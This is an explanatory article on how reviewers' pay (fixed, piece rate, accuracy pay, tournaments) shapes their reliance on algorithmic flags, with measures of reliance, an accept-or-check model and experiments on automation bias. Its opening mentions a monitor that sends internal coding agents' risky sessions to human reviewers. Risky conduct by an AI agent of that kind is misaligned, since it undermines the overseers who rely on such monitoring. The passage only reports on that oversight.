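# How reviewers' pay affects their reliance on algorithmic flags

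## Flags, pay schemes and the measurement of reliance

In algorithmic flagging, software marks an item and a person decides whether the mark is right. Social media companies use it for posts, insurers for claims, and AI developers for the behaviour of their own models. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that sends suspicious agent sessions to human reviewers. The mark is a *flag*, the person who makes the final decision is the *reviewer*, and a decision against the flag is an *override*. *Reliance* is how far the reviewer's decisions follow the algorithm, whether or not the algorithm is right.

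Employers pay reviewers by the hour, by the item, by the correct decision or by rank among colleagues. The pay scheme can change how often reviewers follow a flag and how closely they look at the item first. Many of the usual measures of reliance cannot show whether such a change is for the better.

### From score to decision

A model can give a social network post a score for how likely it is to break a rule. The score alone doesn't determine what happens to the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how, on Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human review team.

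*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form of the rule for that second step. The system, used at Pinterest, takes items that simpler filters could not settle and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for low quality. Items that score below a threshold pass without review, and the rest go to a person.

The threshold determines how accurate the flags are. Pinterest picks its threshold to keep the false negative rate (the share of bad items that slip through) within a target. A team that wants to miss very little will set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), a study of Reddit comments, deliberately used a low threshold. It ran 97 classifiers over each comment and flagged the comment if at least 80 of them agreed, on the reasoning that human annotators would catch the false alarms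 afterwards. Only about 1% of the comments below the threshold broke a norm. Above it, the figure was 9.5%, 12% and 28% in three groups of rising agreement among the classifiers. So even in the top group about seven flags in ten were wrong, and a reviewer who upheld them all would mostly have penalized comments that broke no norm. Upholding every flag might do little harm with a stricter threshold, so the right amount of reliance depends on a setting that the reviewer may not control.

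Flagged items then join a queue. At Meta, each reviewer works through a queue of posts one by one and can pass hard cases to specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. The reviewer upholds or overrides the flag on each post.

Sometimes an auditor checks the reviewer's decisions. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes two ways to do this. In quality sampling, a second person reviews a sample of past decisions. In reverse quality sampling, managers add items with known answers to the ordinary queue. An item of this kind that carries a deliberately wrong flag is a *planted error*, and it tests whether the reviewer is checking at all. An auditor's verdict is also an imperfect measure of the truth, because auditors disagree among themselves. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content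 Reviews* (2023) treats this disagreement as an audit risk in itself.

Items the algorithm passed are harder to learn about. At Pinterest, people review escalated items by default but see a passed item mainly when an audit samples it. Gao and colleagues therefore weight each audited item by the inverse of its chance of selection. If auditors sample one passed item in fifty, each miss they find counts as fifty.

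### Four ways to pay a reviewer

*Fixed pay* does not depend on the number or quality of a reviewer's decisions. A *piece rate* pays for each item processed, whatever the quality. *Accuracy pay* rises with the correctness of the reviewer's own decisions. A *tournament* gives prizes to the highest-ranked reviewers.

Suppose two reviewers work the same shift on the same kind of item. The careful one decides 100 items and gets 90 right. The quick one decides 140 and gets 84 right. Their pay slips might look like this:

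| Scheme | Terms | Careful reviewer | Quick reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | $90 for the shift | $90 | $90 |
| Piece rate | $0.75 per item decided | $75 | $105 |
| Accuracy pay | $1 per correct decision | $90 | $84 |
| Tournament | $60 for the shift, plus $60 for the higher share of correct decisions | $120 | $60 |

The quick reviewer earns more under the piece rate, which rewards volume, and the careful reviewer earns more under accuracy pay, which rewards correctness. A finding about one scheme is therefore no evidence about the other. The careful reviewer also earns more under the tournament, but only because of who else was on shift. Against a colleague with 91% correct, the careful reviewer would have earned $60 for the same work.

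The research uses confusing labels for these schemes, and "fixed" is the most confusing. A scheme should be classified by what would change the amount paid, whatever its label. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment whose baseline condition offered a "fixed reward for correct classifications" of £0.06 each. This is accuracy pay, since a wrong answer earned nothing. *Paying Gig Workers* (2019), a field experiment with freelancers on an online platform, added a "fixed payment per processed order", which is a piece rate. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) use fixed compensation that is truly fixed, and compare it with pay for individual performance and with a tournament.

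Accuracy pay that gives a fixed sum per correct decision still rewards volume if reviewers can choose how many items to take on. If the quick reviewer had got 98 of the 140 right, they would have earned $98 against the careful reviewer's $90, despite making 42 mistakes against 10. Pay schemes can counter this by giving everybody the same number of items, as laboratory experiments commonly do, or by deducting money for errors. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, a review of how 97 studies of human-AI decisions paid their participants, quote a scheme that pays 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducts 2 cents for a wrong one. At the same ratio, a $0.40 deduction per error would leave the careful reviewer with $86 and the quick one with $81.20.

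A flat fee for a batch of items gives workers some of the same incentive to rush as a piece rate, while a salary for a set shift does not. Many of the studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed recruited crowd workers for a flat fee per completed task. One of their examples is a payment of £3.75, which came to £7.09 an hour and so implies about 32 minutes of work. Anyone who clicked through in 16 minutes would have earned about twice that hourly rate.

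Real schemes also mix the types. Of the 97 studies, 83 mentioned a base payment and 52 a bonus. Performance bonuses were usually based on accuracy. One study combined fixed pay with accuracy pay, giving $2.50 plus 5 cents for each correctly labelled review. Another used a tournament, reserving large bonuses for the two annotators who made the most virtual money.

### Weight of advice

Many experiments on reliance use numbers in place of flags. The participant estimates something, say the price of a flat, then sees the algorithm's estimate and gives a final answer. The standard measure is the *weight of advice*:

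weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 60, the advice is 100 and the final estimate is 80, the person has moved 20 of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the person ignored the advice and stayed at 60, and 1 if they adopted it and moved to 100.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio can leave this range. Someone who moves away from the advice, from 60 to 50, has a weight of −0.25, and someone who overshoots to 110 has a weight of 1.25. The ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 98 and advice of 100, a final answer of 103 gives a weight of 2.5, although the person has barely moved. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined.

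The same paper derives a second interpretation of the measure. If people average the two estimates according to how precise they believe each to be, a weight *w* means that they treat the advice as *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. At 0.5 they treat the two as equally precise, and at 0.8 they treat the advice as four times as precise. A weight of 1 would require the advice to be infinitely more precise, so a person who adopts the advice outright is treating their own first estimate as worthless.

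These beliefs can be wrong, though, and the formula does not include the true value. In the example, the person who stopped at 80 has a weight of 0.5 whatever the true price is. They should have adopted the advice fully if the true price is 100, and kept their original estimate if it is 60.

### Yes-or-no flags

A reviewer who can only uphold or override a flag cannot move partway toward it, so the simplest measure of their reliance is the share of flags they uphold, which researchers call the *agreement fraction*. To assess the quality of that reliance, one has to calculate the share separately for correct and incorrect flags.

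Here are two reviewers who each decide the same 100 flagged items. The algorithm is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20.

| | A upholds | A overrides | B upholds | B overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag correct (80 items) | 76 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Flag incorrect (20 items) | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

Reviewers A and B each judge 100 flags, 80 of which are correct, and both uphold 80% of them. Reviewer A upholds 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the incorrect ones, and makes 92 right decisions. Reviewer B upholds 80% of each kind, as a person would by overriding every fifth flag without looking, and makes 68 right decisions. Upholding every flag would have given 80 right decisions.

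Suppose a new pay scheme raises the share of flags each reviewer follows from 80% to 90%. Only 80 flags are correct, so at least 10 of the 90 that each reviewer now upholds must be wrong. A therefore cannot score above 90 and has become worse. At most 20 of B's 90 can be wrong, so B scores at least 70 and has improved. Both results hold whichever extra flags the reviewers follow. An experiment that reported only the ten-point rise in reliance would not distinguish these cases. Evidence that a pay scheme raises or lowers reliance is therefore not enough to show that it improves reliance.

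For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) selected 22 experiments that each used some objective measure of appropriate reliance. Eight of the 22 also reported the agreement fraction, which by itself does not show whether a reviewer followed the right flags. Raees and Papangelis excluded several other studies because they reported only measures of this kind.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration

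*Over-reliance*, as Holstein and colleagues use the word, is following the algorithm when the reviewer's own judgement would have been better. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the algorithm when following it would have been better. A reviewer with *calibrated reliance* follows the algorithm when it is better than their own judgement and overrides it when it is not.

All three definitions compare the algorithm with a particular person, and *Explain To Decide* (2023) also treats the relative accuracy of human and machine as essential to judging reliance. If the algorithm is right nine times in ten on some kind of item, the reviewer is right seven times in ten, and the reviewer can't tell which flags are wrong, then following every flag is calibrated reliance, even though one flag in ten will be wrong.

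Much of the research uses a cruder rule, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view: accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. About half of their 22 studies take this view. It needs no information about what the person would have done alone, and for that reason it can mislead. Suppose B had judged all 100 items before seeing any flags:

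- On the 20 items with incorrect flags, B was right about 12 at first. B held on to 4 of those judgements and gave up 8. On the other 8 items B had made the same mistake as the algorithm, and upheld the flag.
- On the 80 items with correct flags, B was wrong about 20 at first, and came round to the flag on only 4 of them.

On the traditional view, B over-relied on the algorithm in 16 cases. B would have been wrong anyway in 8 of those, so the algorithm caused the error in only 8. B also under-relied on it in 16 cases. One person can make both errors, and a single figure for reliance lets them cancel out. B's correct judgements fell from 72 to 68, so the flags did net harm even though B appeared to follow them at a sensible rate.

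If researchers record first judgements, they can use more precise measures of reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for them. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the algorithm's answer. B disagreed on 32 items and switched on 12, a fraction of 0.375. B's agreement rate was much higher, at 0.80, because B would have agreed on most items anyway. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first judgements that the person corrected when the algorithm was right (4 of 20 for B, or 0.2). *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first judgements that the person kept when the algorithm was wrong (4 of 12, or 0.33). A calibrated reviewer scores high on both relative measures.

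Some measures of reliance require a record of the reviewer's judgement before they see the algorithm's advice. In 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, people made a decision, saw the advice, then decided again. In a working review queue, reviewers usually see an item because the algorithm has flagged it, so there is no earlier opinion on record. Audits and planted errors can still show how often reviewers uphold bad flags, but not what they would have thought without the flag.

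A log of decisions also doesn't distinguish a reviewer who studied an item and agreed with the flag from one who upheld it unread. Experiments have approached this problem in two ways. Greiner and colleagues measured how long participants spent on the task. Holstein and colleagues had participants choose, for each image, whether to accept the AI's label or solve the item themselves, and counted a participant's own answer as independent work even when it matched the label.

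## When accepting a flag pays better than checking it

Holstein and colleagues had a model of how reviewers choose between accepting the AI's label and solving the image themselves, so they gave their participants that choice. In the model, a reviewer can over-rely on an algorithm without being careless or trusting it too much. They may know exactly how accurate it is and still accept flags they would have judged better themselves, because the extra correct decisions would not earn them enough to justify the effort.

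The model builds on *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), in which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues wanted to train classifiers to be more useful to a human partner, even if that made the classifiers less accurate. To do this, they needed a rule for when the partner would accept a recommendation. Holstein and colleagues used the same rule to study pay.

### The accept-or-check model

A reviewer can *accept* a flag, upholding it without further work, or *check* it, setting the flag aside and judging the item from scratch. Either way, a correct decision earns a reward R and a wrong one incurs a penalty L. Checking also takes effort, which reduces the reviewer's payoff by C whether their answer is right or wrong.

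| | Decision correct | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | R | −L |
| Check | R − C | −L − C |

Let A be the probability that the flag is right, and H the probability that the reviewer is right after checking. The average payoffs are:

accepting: A × R − (1 − A) × L = A × (R + L) − L

checking: H × R − (1 − H) × L − C = H × (R + L) − L − C

Accepting pays at least as well as checking when A × (R + L) ≥ H × (R + L) − C. Dividing by R + L gives the rule:

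accept if A ≥ H − C ÷ (R + L)

If checking took no effort, the reviewer would accept a flag whenever it was at least as accurate as their own judgement, which is calibrated reliance. The effort of checking lowers the accuracy they require, so they over-rely on every flag that meets this lower threshold but is less accurate than their own judgement.

Suppose a reviewer earns 6p for each correct decision, as in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, with no penalty for a wrong one. Checking a flag takes effort that the reviewer values at 1p and leads to the right decision 85% of the time. That effort lowers the accuracy at which accepting a flag becomes worthwhile by about 17 percentage points, from 85% to about 68%. If a flag is right 70% of the time, accepting it earns 4.2p on average, while checking it earns 5.1p less 1p of effort, or 4.1p. The reviewer gains 0.1p by accepting each such flag,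 but the employer gets 15 more wrong decisions per hundred than if the reviewer had checked.

With a reward of 60p the bar rises to 83%. Accepting the same flag now earns 42p and checking it earns 50p.

The reward and the penalty matter only through their sum, which is the difference in pay between a right and a wrong decision. That difference is the reviewer's *stake*. A reward of 3p with a penalty of 3p gives the same bar as a reward of 6p with no penalty, although the reviewer takes home less. For a reviewer who is right 85% of the time, the bar moves like this:

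| Stake per decision | Bar if checking costs 1p | Bar if checking costs 3p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | accepts any flag | accepts any flag |
| 2p | 35% | accepts any flag |
| 6p | 68% | 35% |
| 12p | 77% | 60% |
| 60p | 83% | 80% |

Holstein and colleagues call the gap between the bar and the reviewer's own accuracy a misalignment, which disappears only when checking takes no effort. That goes a little too far, because checking isn't always worth the effort. If a wrong decision costs the employer £1 and a check costs the reviewer 1p, a bar of 84% minimises their combined costs, and that is slightly below the reviewer's own accuracy of 85%. The problem in the example is that the employer has £1 at stake on each decision and the reviewer has 6p.

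### What the model implies about fixed pay

Under fixed pay, there is no reward or penalty, so the rule would divide by zero. Reviewers earn the same wage whether they accept a flag or check it. If checking takes any effort at all, a reviewer motivated only by money would accept every flag without checking, even one that is almost certainly wrong.

Low pay for accuracy can have the same effect. At 1p per correct decision, reviewers whose checks are right 85% of the time can gain at most 0.85p from a check that takes effort they value at 1p. If the reward is below about 1.2p, they do best to accept every flag.

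Holstein and colleagues single out content moderation, medical diagnosis and legal review as fields where the problem may be serious. Large caseloads and time pressure keep the cost of effort high there, and pay may not reflect what an independent judgement is worth. (Under a piece rate, the time spent on a check also costs the reviewer the pay for the next item.)

Any salaried reviewer who does check flags must have something at stake besides the wage. In the model, fear of dismissal works like a penalty and pride in being right works like a reward. If losing the job would cost a reviewer £2,000, and each wrong decision carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of dismissal, the expected penalty for a wrong decision is 2p. With a check costing 1p, that puts the bar at 35%. If the reviewer would also pay 4p to be right, the stake rises to 6p and the bar to 68%, the same as under accuracy pay. These amounts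 are invented, and an employer would find it hard to measure the real ones. Holstein and colleagues accept that their experiment leaves out motives such as career advancement and professional commitment. The fixed-pay result is therefore best read as showing only that the pay itself adds nothing to the reviewer's stake in being right.

### Experiments that varied the stake

If the model is right, a larger stake should reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the fourth of its five experiments. The researchers showed 114 people large mazes with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of the right one. They simulated the AI, so they controlled when it was wrong. Each participant did one block of mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and another for 50 cents, in random order. Half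 also saw the AI's route highlighted, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

Participants accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95% credible interval from 0.41 to 1.46, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. Its size is harder to interpret because the estimate comes from a statistical model and is not in percentage points. If it is in log-odds, the usual scale for a yes-or-no outcome, a person who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at 1 cent would have accepted about 28% of them at 50 cents.

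This is the clearest support for the model, but it comes from an extreme contrast. The usual base pay in these experiments was $4 for 20 minutes, so 1 cent was worth three seconds of a participant's time and 50 cents was worth two and a half minutes. The low bonus was close to no accuracy pay at all, so an employer considering doubling a 6p reward can't learn much from the result. Participants also saw both rates, which may have made the low one seem worse than it would have alone. Going by the design, each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported only over-reliance for this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether participants also rejected more of the correct suggestions.

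Highlighting the route had a larger effect than the money. The estimated difference between participants with and without the highlight was 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). In the model, the highlight reduces the effort required, because following a marked line until it hits a wall is much easier than solving the maze.

In their fifth experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured that kind of effort in money. Participants chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which participants valued the two options equally. On medium-sized mazes, people would give up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for one written out in words. At 10 cents per 100 credits, that is about 2 cents a maze. An effort cost of a penny or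 so is therefore realistic for small online tasks, though it will be much higher for a moderator who has to watch a ten-minute video.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared fixed pay with accuracy pay at two levels. Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's prediction and then judged again. Forty workers expected fixed pay, and another 45 expected a bonus for accuracy. For half of the reviews, the bonus started at $2 and fell by 80 cents with each error. For the other half, it started at $1 and fell by 10 cents with each error.

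Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure improves the use of AI advice, but their results give this only weak support:

- At the high stake, workers corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right than the fixed-pay group did (p = 0.008). They were no better at holding on to a correct answer when the AI was wrong.
- At the low stake, they gave up more of their correct answers to a wrong AI than the fixed-pay group did (p = 0.013).
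- Both effects were tiny, at 0.023 and −0.021 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.
- Accuracy was 48% under fixed pay and 49% under accuracy pay. Guessing would have given 50%.

When Haduong and Smith repeated the experiment with 76 workers and added explanations of the AI's predictions, the improvement at the high stake was no longer significant, but the loss of correct answers at the low stake remained. They rejected about three quarters of all submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks, so the workers they analysed were an unusually attentive minority.

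The experiment was also a weaker test of higher stakes than the difference between 80 cents and 10 cents suggests. Each worker judged eight reviews at the 80-cent stake, and a third error used up the whole bonus, so further errors cost nothing. For a worker who was right half the time, getting one more review right was worth about 12 cents on average at the high stake, compared with 10 cents at the low stake. Workers who expected to be right more often would have seen a bigger difference.

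Another paper with the same main title, Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2025), suggests the opposite. Johnson asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of virtual creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone, then the same pictures with an AI's suggestions, 28 of which were correct. The low-stakes group could earn up to £1.50, with deductions for accuracy below 75% and no pay at 60%. The high-stakes group could earn up to £4.50, with deductions below 90% and no pay at 75%. Johnson also told the high-stakes group that the disease was life-threatening.

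Someone who followed every AI suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Under the announced rules, that would have earned about £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group, so the high-stakes group had a much stronger financial reason to look for the AI's mistakes. They spent longer on each picture but accepted more of the wrong suggestions, and their accuracy was no better. People who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct judgement against a wrong suggestion, but only in the low-stakes group.

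Johnson suggests that participants who could not verify their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility. The sample was small, and the money and the story about the disease changed together, so the result can't be attributed to pay alone. Still, it can't happen under the model, where a larger stake raises the bar for accepting a flag, so acceptance can only fall or stay the same.

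*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that an accuracy bonus had no statistically significant effect on raters' accuracy and did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Raters with an AI assistant that supplied search results and evidence were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Raters with no assistant were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it.

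The kind of task probably explains part of this disagreement. In a maze, anyone who traces the route to the end knows whether the exit is right, so effort reliably leads to a correct answer. The workers who judged hotel reviews did no better than chance, and it isn't clear that trying harder would have helped them. In the model, if a reviewer is right only half the time even after checking, the bar never rises above 50%, so no stake makes it worth checking a flag that is right more than half the time. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on crowd work, which found that performance pay raised quality only on tasks where effort makes a difference. An employer should therefore find out whether checking makes reviewers more accurate before paying them more to do it.

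### A quick look, and other options the model leaves out

The model gives the reviewer only two choices, but people can also do something in between. Bansal and colleagues treated the all-or-nothing choice as a simplification and expected users to combine the AI's recommendation with their own reasoning. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise separate verifying the AI's answer from doing the whole task alone.

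A quick look at a flag can earn a reviewer more than either accepting it blindly or judging the case from scratch. Suppose a flag is right 80% of the time, and a glance that costs 0.2p of effort exposes half of the wrong flags without casting doubt on any correct ones. A reviewer who glances is right 90% of the time. At 6p per correct decision, they earn 5.2p after effort, compared with 4.8p for accepting blindly and 4.1p for judging from scratch with 85% accuracy. The two-choice model leaves out the glance and would have this reviewer accept blindly, so it will overstate over-reliance wherever a partial check takes little effort.

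Some reviewers can also decline to decide, as when a moderator passes a hard case to a specialist. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which participants could suspend judgement. In one, paying for correct answers made participants more likely to suspend judgement, whether or not AI advice was available. In another, payment didn't have this effect, but participants asked for the AI's advice less often when money was at stake. Money can therefore change whether people consult an algorithm at all, but reviewers working through a queue of flagged items usually don't have that choice.

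### When the reviewer misjudges the accuracies

The reviewer in the model knows how accurate each flag is and how accurate they would be themselves. Bansal and colleagues assume that the algorithm's stated confidence is correct and that users believe it. Holstein and colleagues adjusted their AI's confidence scores to match its real accuracy and displayed them in four bands.

Without that adjustment, a reviewer can over-rely on a flag for reasons unrelated to pay. For example, a flag might show 75% confidence but be right only 60% of the time. The reviewer who is right 85% of the time accepts it, expecting 4.5p, but earns 3.6p on average, when checking would have earned 4.1p. Better information about the algorithm would help this reviewer even if their pay stayed the same. Haduong and Smith told their workers nothing about the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews the researchers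 had sampled, yet five workers said they found AI trustworthy.

Bansal and colleagues warn that the policy they modelled can be dangerous in practice. A person who stops thinking whenever the algorithm is confident will miss a new kind of failure, even if high confidence has been a good guide in the past.

### Why the model can't explain under-reliance

In the model, the effort of checking can only lower the accuracy a flag needs for a reviewer to accept it. However large the stake, the reviewer never rejects a flag that is more accurate than their own judgement, so under-reliance cannot occur.

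People do under-rely on algorithms, including in the experiments above. In Holstein and colleagues' accuracy-pay condition, participants still chose to solve for themselves 27% of the images on which the AI did better than people, although some may have been reacting sensibly to a low confidence score. In Johnson's study, participants who were wrong at first typically took the AI's correct suggestion only about two thirds of the time.

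Overconfidence is one possible reason reviewers check flags when accepting them would pay better. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 95%. If a correct decision pays 6p and checking has an effort cost of 1p, they will accept only flags that are right more than 78% of the time. They will check a flag that is right 75% of the time, earning an average of 3.2p after effort instead of the 4.5p they would get by accepting it. Raising the payment to 60p makes this worse, because the threshold rises to 93%. The reviewer then checks even flags that are right 90% of the time, losing an average of 13p on each. A pay rise that stops some reviewers from over-relying on flags to save effort can therefore make overconfident reviewers under-rely on them even more.

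## Experiments on over-reliance when pay stays the same

Reviewers can start checking less even when their pay stays the same. In the accept-or-check model, a more accurate flag is more likely to meet the threshold for accepting it, so improving the algorithm can reduce checking, just as cutting the stake does. Each experiment below gave all its participants the same pay terms and varied something else, usually the algorithm. Some of those terms included a bonus for accuracy, so pay was not always fixed.

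### Why a better algorithm can lower joint accuracy

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who decides whether to interview a candidate, who is either good or bad. An algorithm gives the candidate a score between 0 and 1, which the recruiter uses to work out how likely the candidate is to be good. The recruiter can then go with the more likely answer or study the application. Studying it always reveals whether the candidate is good, but takes effort C. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so C is the effort as a share of what a right decision is worth.

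As in the accept-or-check model, the recruiter then studies an application only if the candidate's chance of being good is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, they study the candidates whose chance is between 10% and 90% and follow the algorithm on the rest.

A better algorithm's scores are right more often, but they also put more candidates outside that range, so the recruiter studies fewer applications. When the recruiter stops studying an application, their decision on it goes from certainly right to probably right.

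In the model, a number *a* sets the algorithm's precision. A good candidate's score *s* has the density a × s^(a−1), and a bad candidate's has the mirror image, a × (1 − s)^(a−1). If half of the candidates are good and C is 0.1, these formulas give:

| Precision *a* | Algorithm's accuracy alone | Applications left unstudied | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 99.0% |
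| 3 | 87.5% | 59% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 90% | 99.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Joint accuracy falls as the algorithm improves from 75% to 87.5%, then recovers as it improves further. The fall is small here, and the recruiter studies 39 fewer applications in every hundred, so some employers would still prefer the better algorithm. The fall also depends on pay. Doubling the stake halves C to 0.05, which reduces errors with the 87.5% algorithm from 1.6% to 0.65%.

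Dell'Acqua's model assumes that studying always reveals the truth. He accepts that this is unrealistic and argues that the tension would survive without it. His second result, that recruiters who underestimate the algorithm never make worse decisions because of it, also follows from this assumption. Extra checking can't do harm in the model because it never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so the model leaves out overconfident reviewers who override correct flags.

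### An experiment with professional recruiters

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters with at least a year's experience through an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer.

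He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no algorithm. The others had algorithms that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and their instructions told them which. Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their algorithm, and learned after each whether they had been right. Only the remaining 32 counted, and recruiters got no feedback on those.

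Recruiters in all four groups had the same pay terms. Each received their usual hourly rate for one hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 that rose with their accuracy. The hourly rates averaged $40.25 and ranged from $5 to $100. If the bonus rose evenly over the 32 decisions, each right answer earned about 63 cents, just under a minute's pay at the average rate.

These are the results without the 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, adjusted for differences between the groups:

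| | No algorithm | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Perfect algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The evidence is fairly weak for the headline finding that recruiters did worse with the 85% algorithm than with the 75% one. The gap in the share of correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer in the accuracy score, which also takes into account how confident recruiters were in each decision (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

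The difference in time is much more certain. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent about as long on each application as those with no algorithm, while the 75% algorithm made recruiters spend half as long again. "Falling asleep" is therefore an odd description of the difference. Most of the 75% algorithm's gain in accuracy came from recruiters who reported considerable experience. They got 3.1 percentage points more decisions right than similar recruiters without an algorithm, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 points.

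Recruiters with the 85% algorithm would also have done better by following it every time, which would have raised their accuracy from 74% to 85%. The averages in the table imply that they upheld about half of its wrong recommendations and rejected about a fifth of its right ones. Because most recommendations were right, rejecting right ones led to more wrong decisions (about 18 per hundred) than following wrong ones (about 7). Even the group with the perfect algorithm, who had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, rejected 15% of its recommendations.

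(The same calculation for the 75% algorithm implies that recruiters upheld only one in twenty of its wrong recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who were wrong on 28% of applications when working alone, so the figures for following the algorithm may not be a simple count of matching decisions.)

The manuscript lists no journal, so it is best treated as a working paper. It needs another edit because one passage misstates the number of recruiters as 44. But Dell’Acqua registered the hypotheses and both accuracy measures before contacting any recruiters, so he did not pick the more favourable measure afterwards.

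### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists studied over-reliance on machines in aircraft cockpits long before this. They call it *automation bias* and divide it into two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

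A reviewer makes a commission error by upholding a wrong flag, and an omission error by missing a harmful post because the algorithm didn't flag it. Reviewers who see only flagged items can't catch the harmful posts the algorithm missed, so paying them differently for their decisions can't reduce omission errors.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The experiment in the report had 80 students, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the same number for the 1999 paper.

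The students took part for course credit, and their accuracy didn't affect what they received. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in line while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to a hundred events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map never did. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions.

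| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all events (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. This is over-reliance even on a strict definition, because they could have found the right answer by glancing at the gauges. The aid still helped on balance. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided participants outperformed those with the aid, but in the NASA figures this holds for the six unannounced events and not for all 100.

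On average, the students thought that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so too much faith in it can't fully explain their over-reliance. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility tended to follow more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid. Students told they *must* verify still followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions. Explaining the two kinds of error worked better, cutting commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59, but it had no significant effect on omissions.

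Counts like these do not show whether people looked at the gauges first. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes *weak* automation bias, where people don't consult contrary evidence they could easily check, from *strong* automation bias, where they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A larger stake could plausibly reduce the weak kind by making it worth the effort to look. People with the strong kind already know of the evidence, so paying them to look harder may achieve little.

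### Accountability without extra pay

An organisation can also hold people accountable for their decisions without changing their pay. In the accept-or-check model, having to explain a mistake to a supervisor works like a penalty. Skitka, Mosier and their collaborators tested whether accountability reduces automation bias and found mixed results.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability on two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) and reported a benefit among those who perceived themselves as accountable. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

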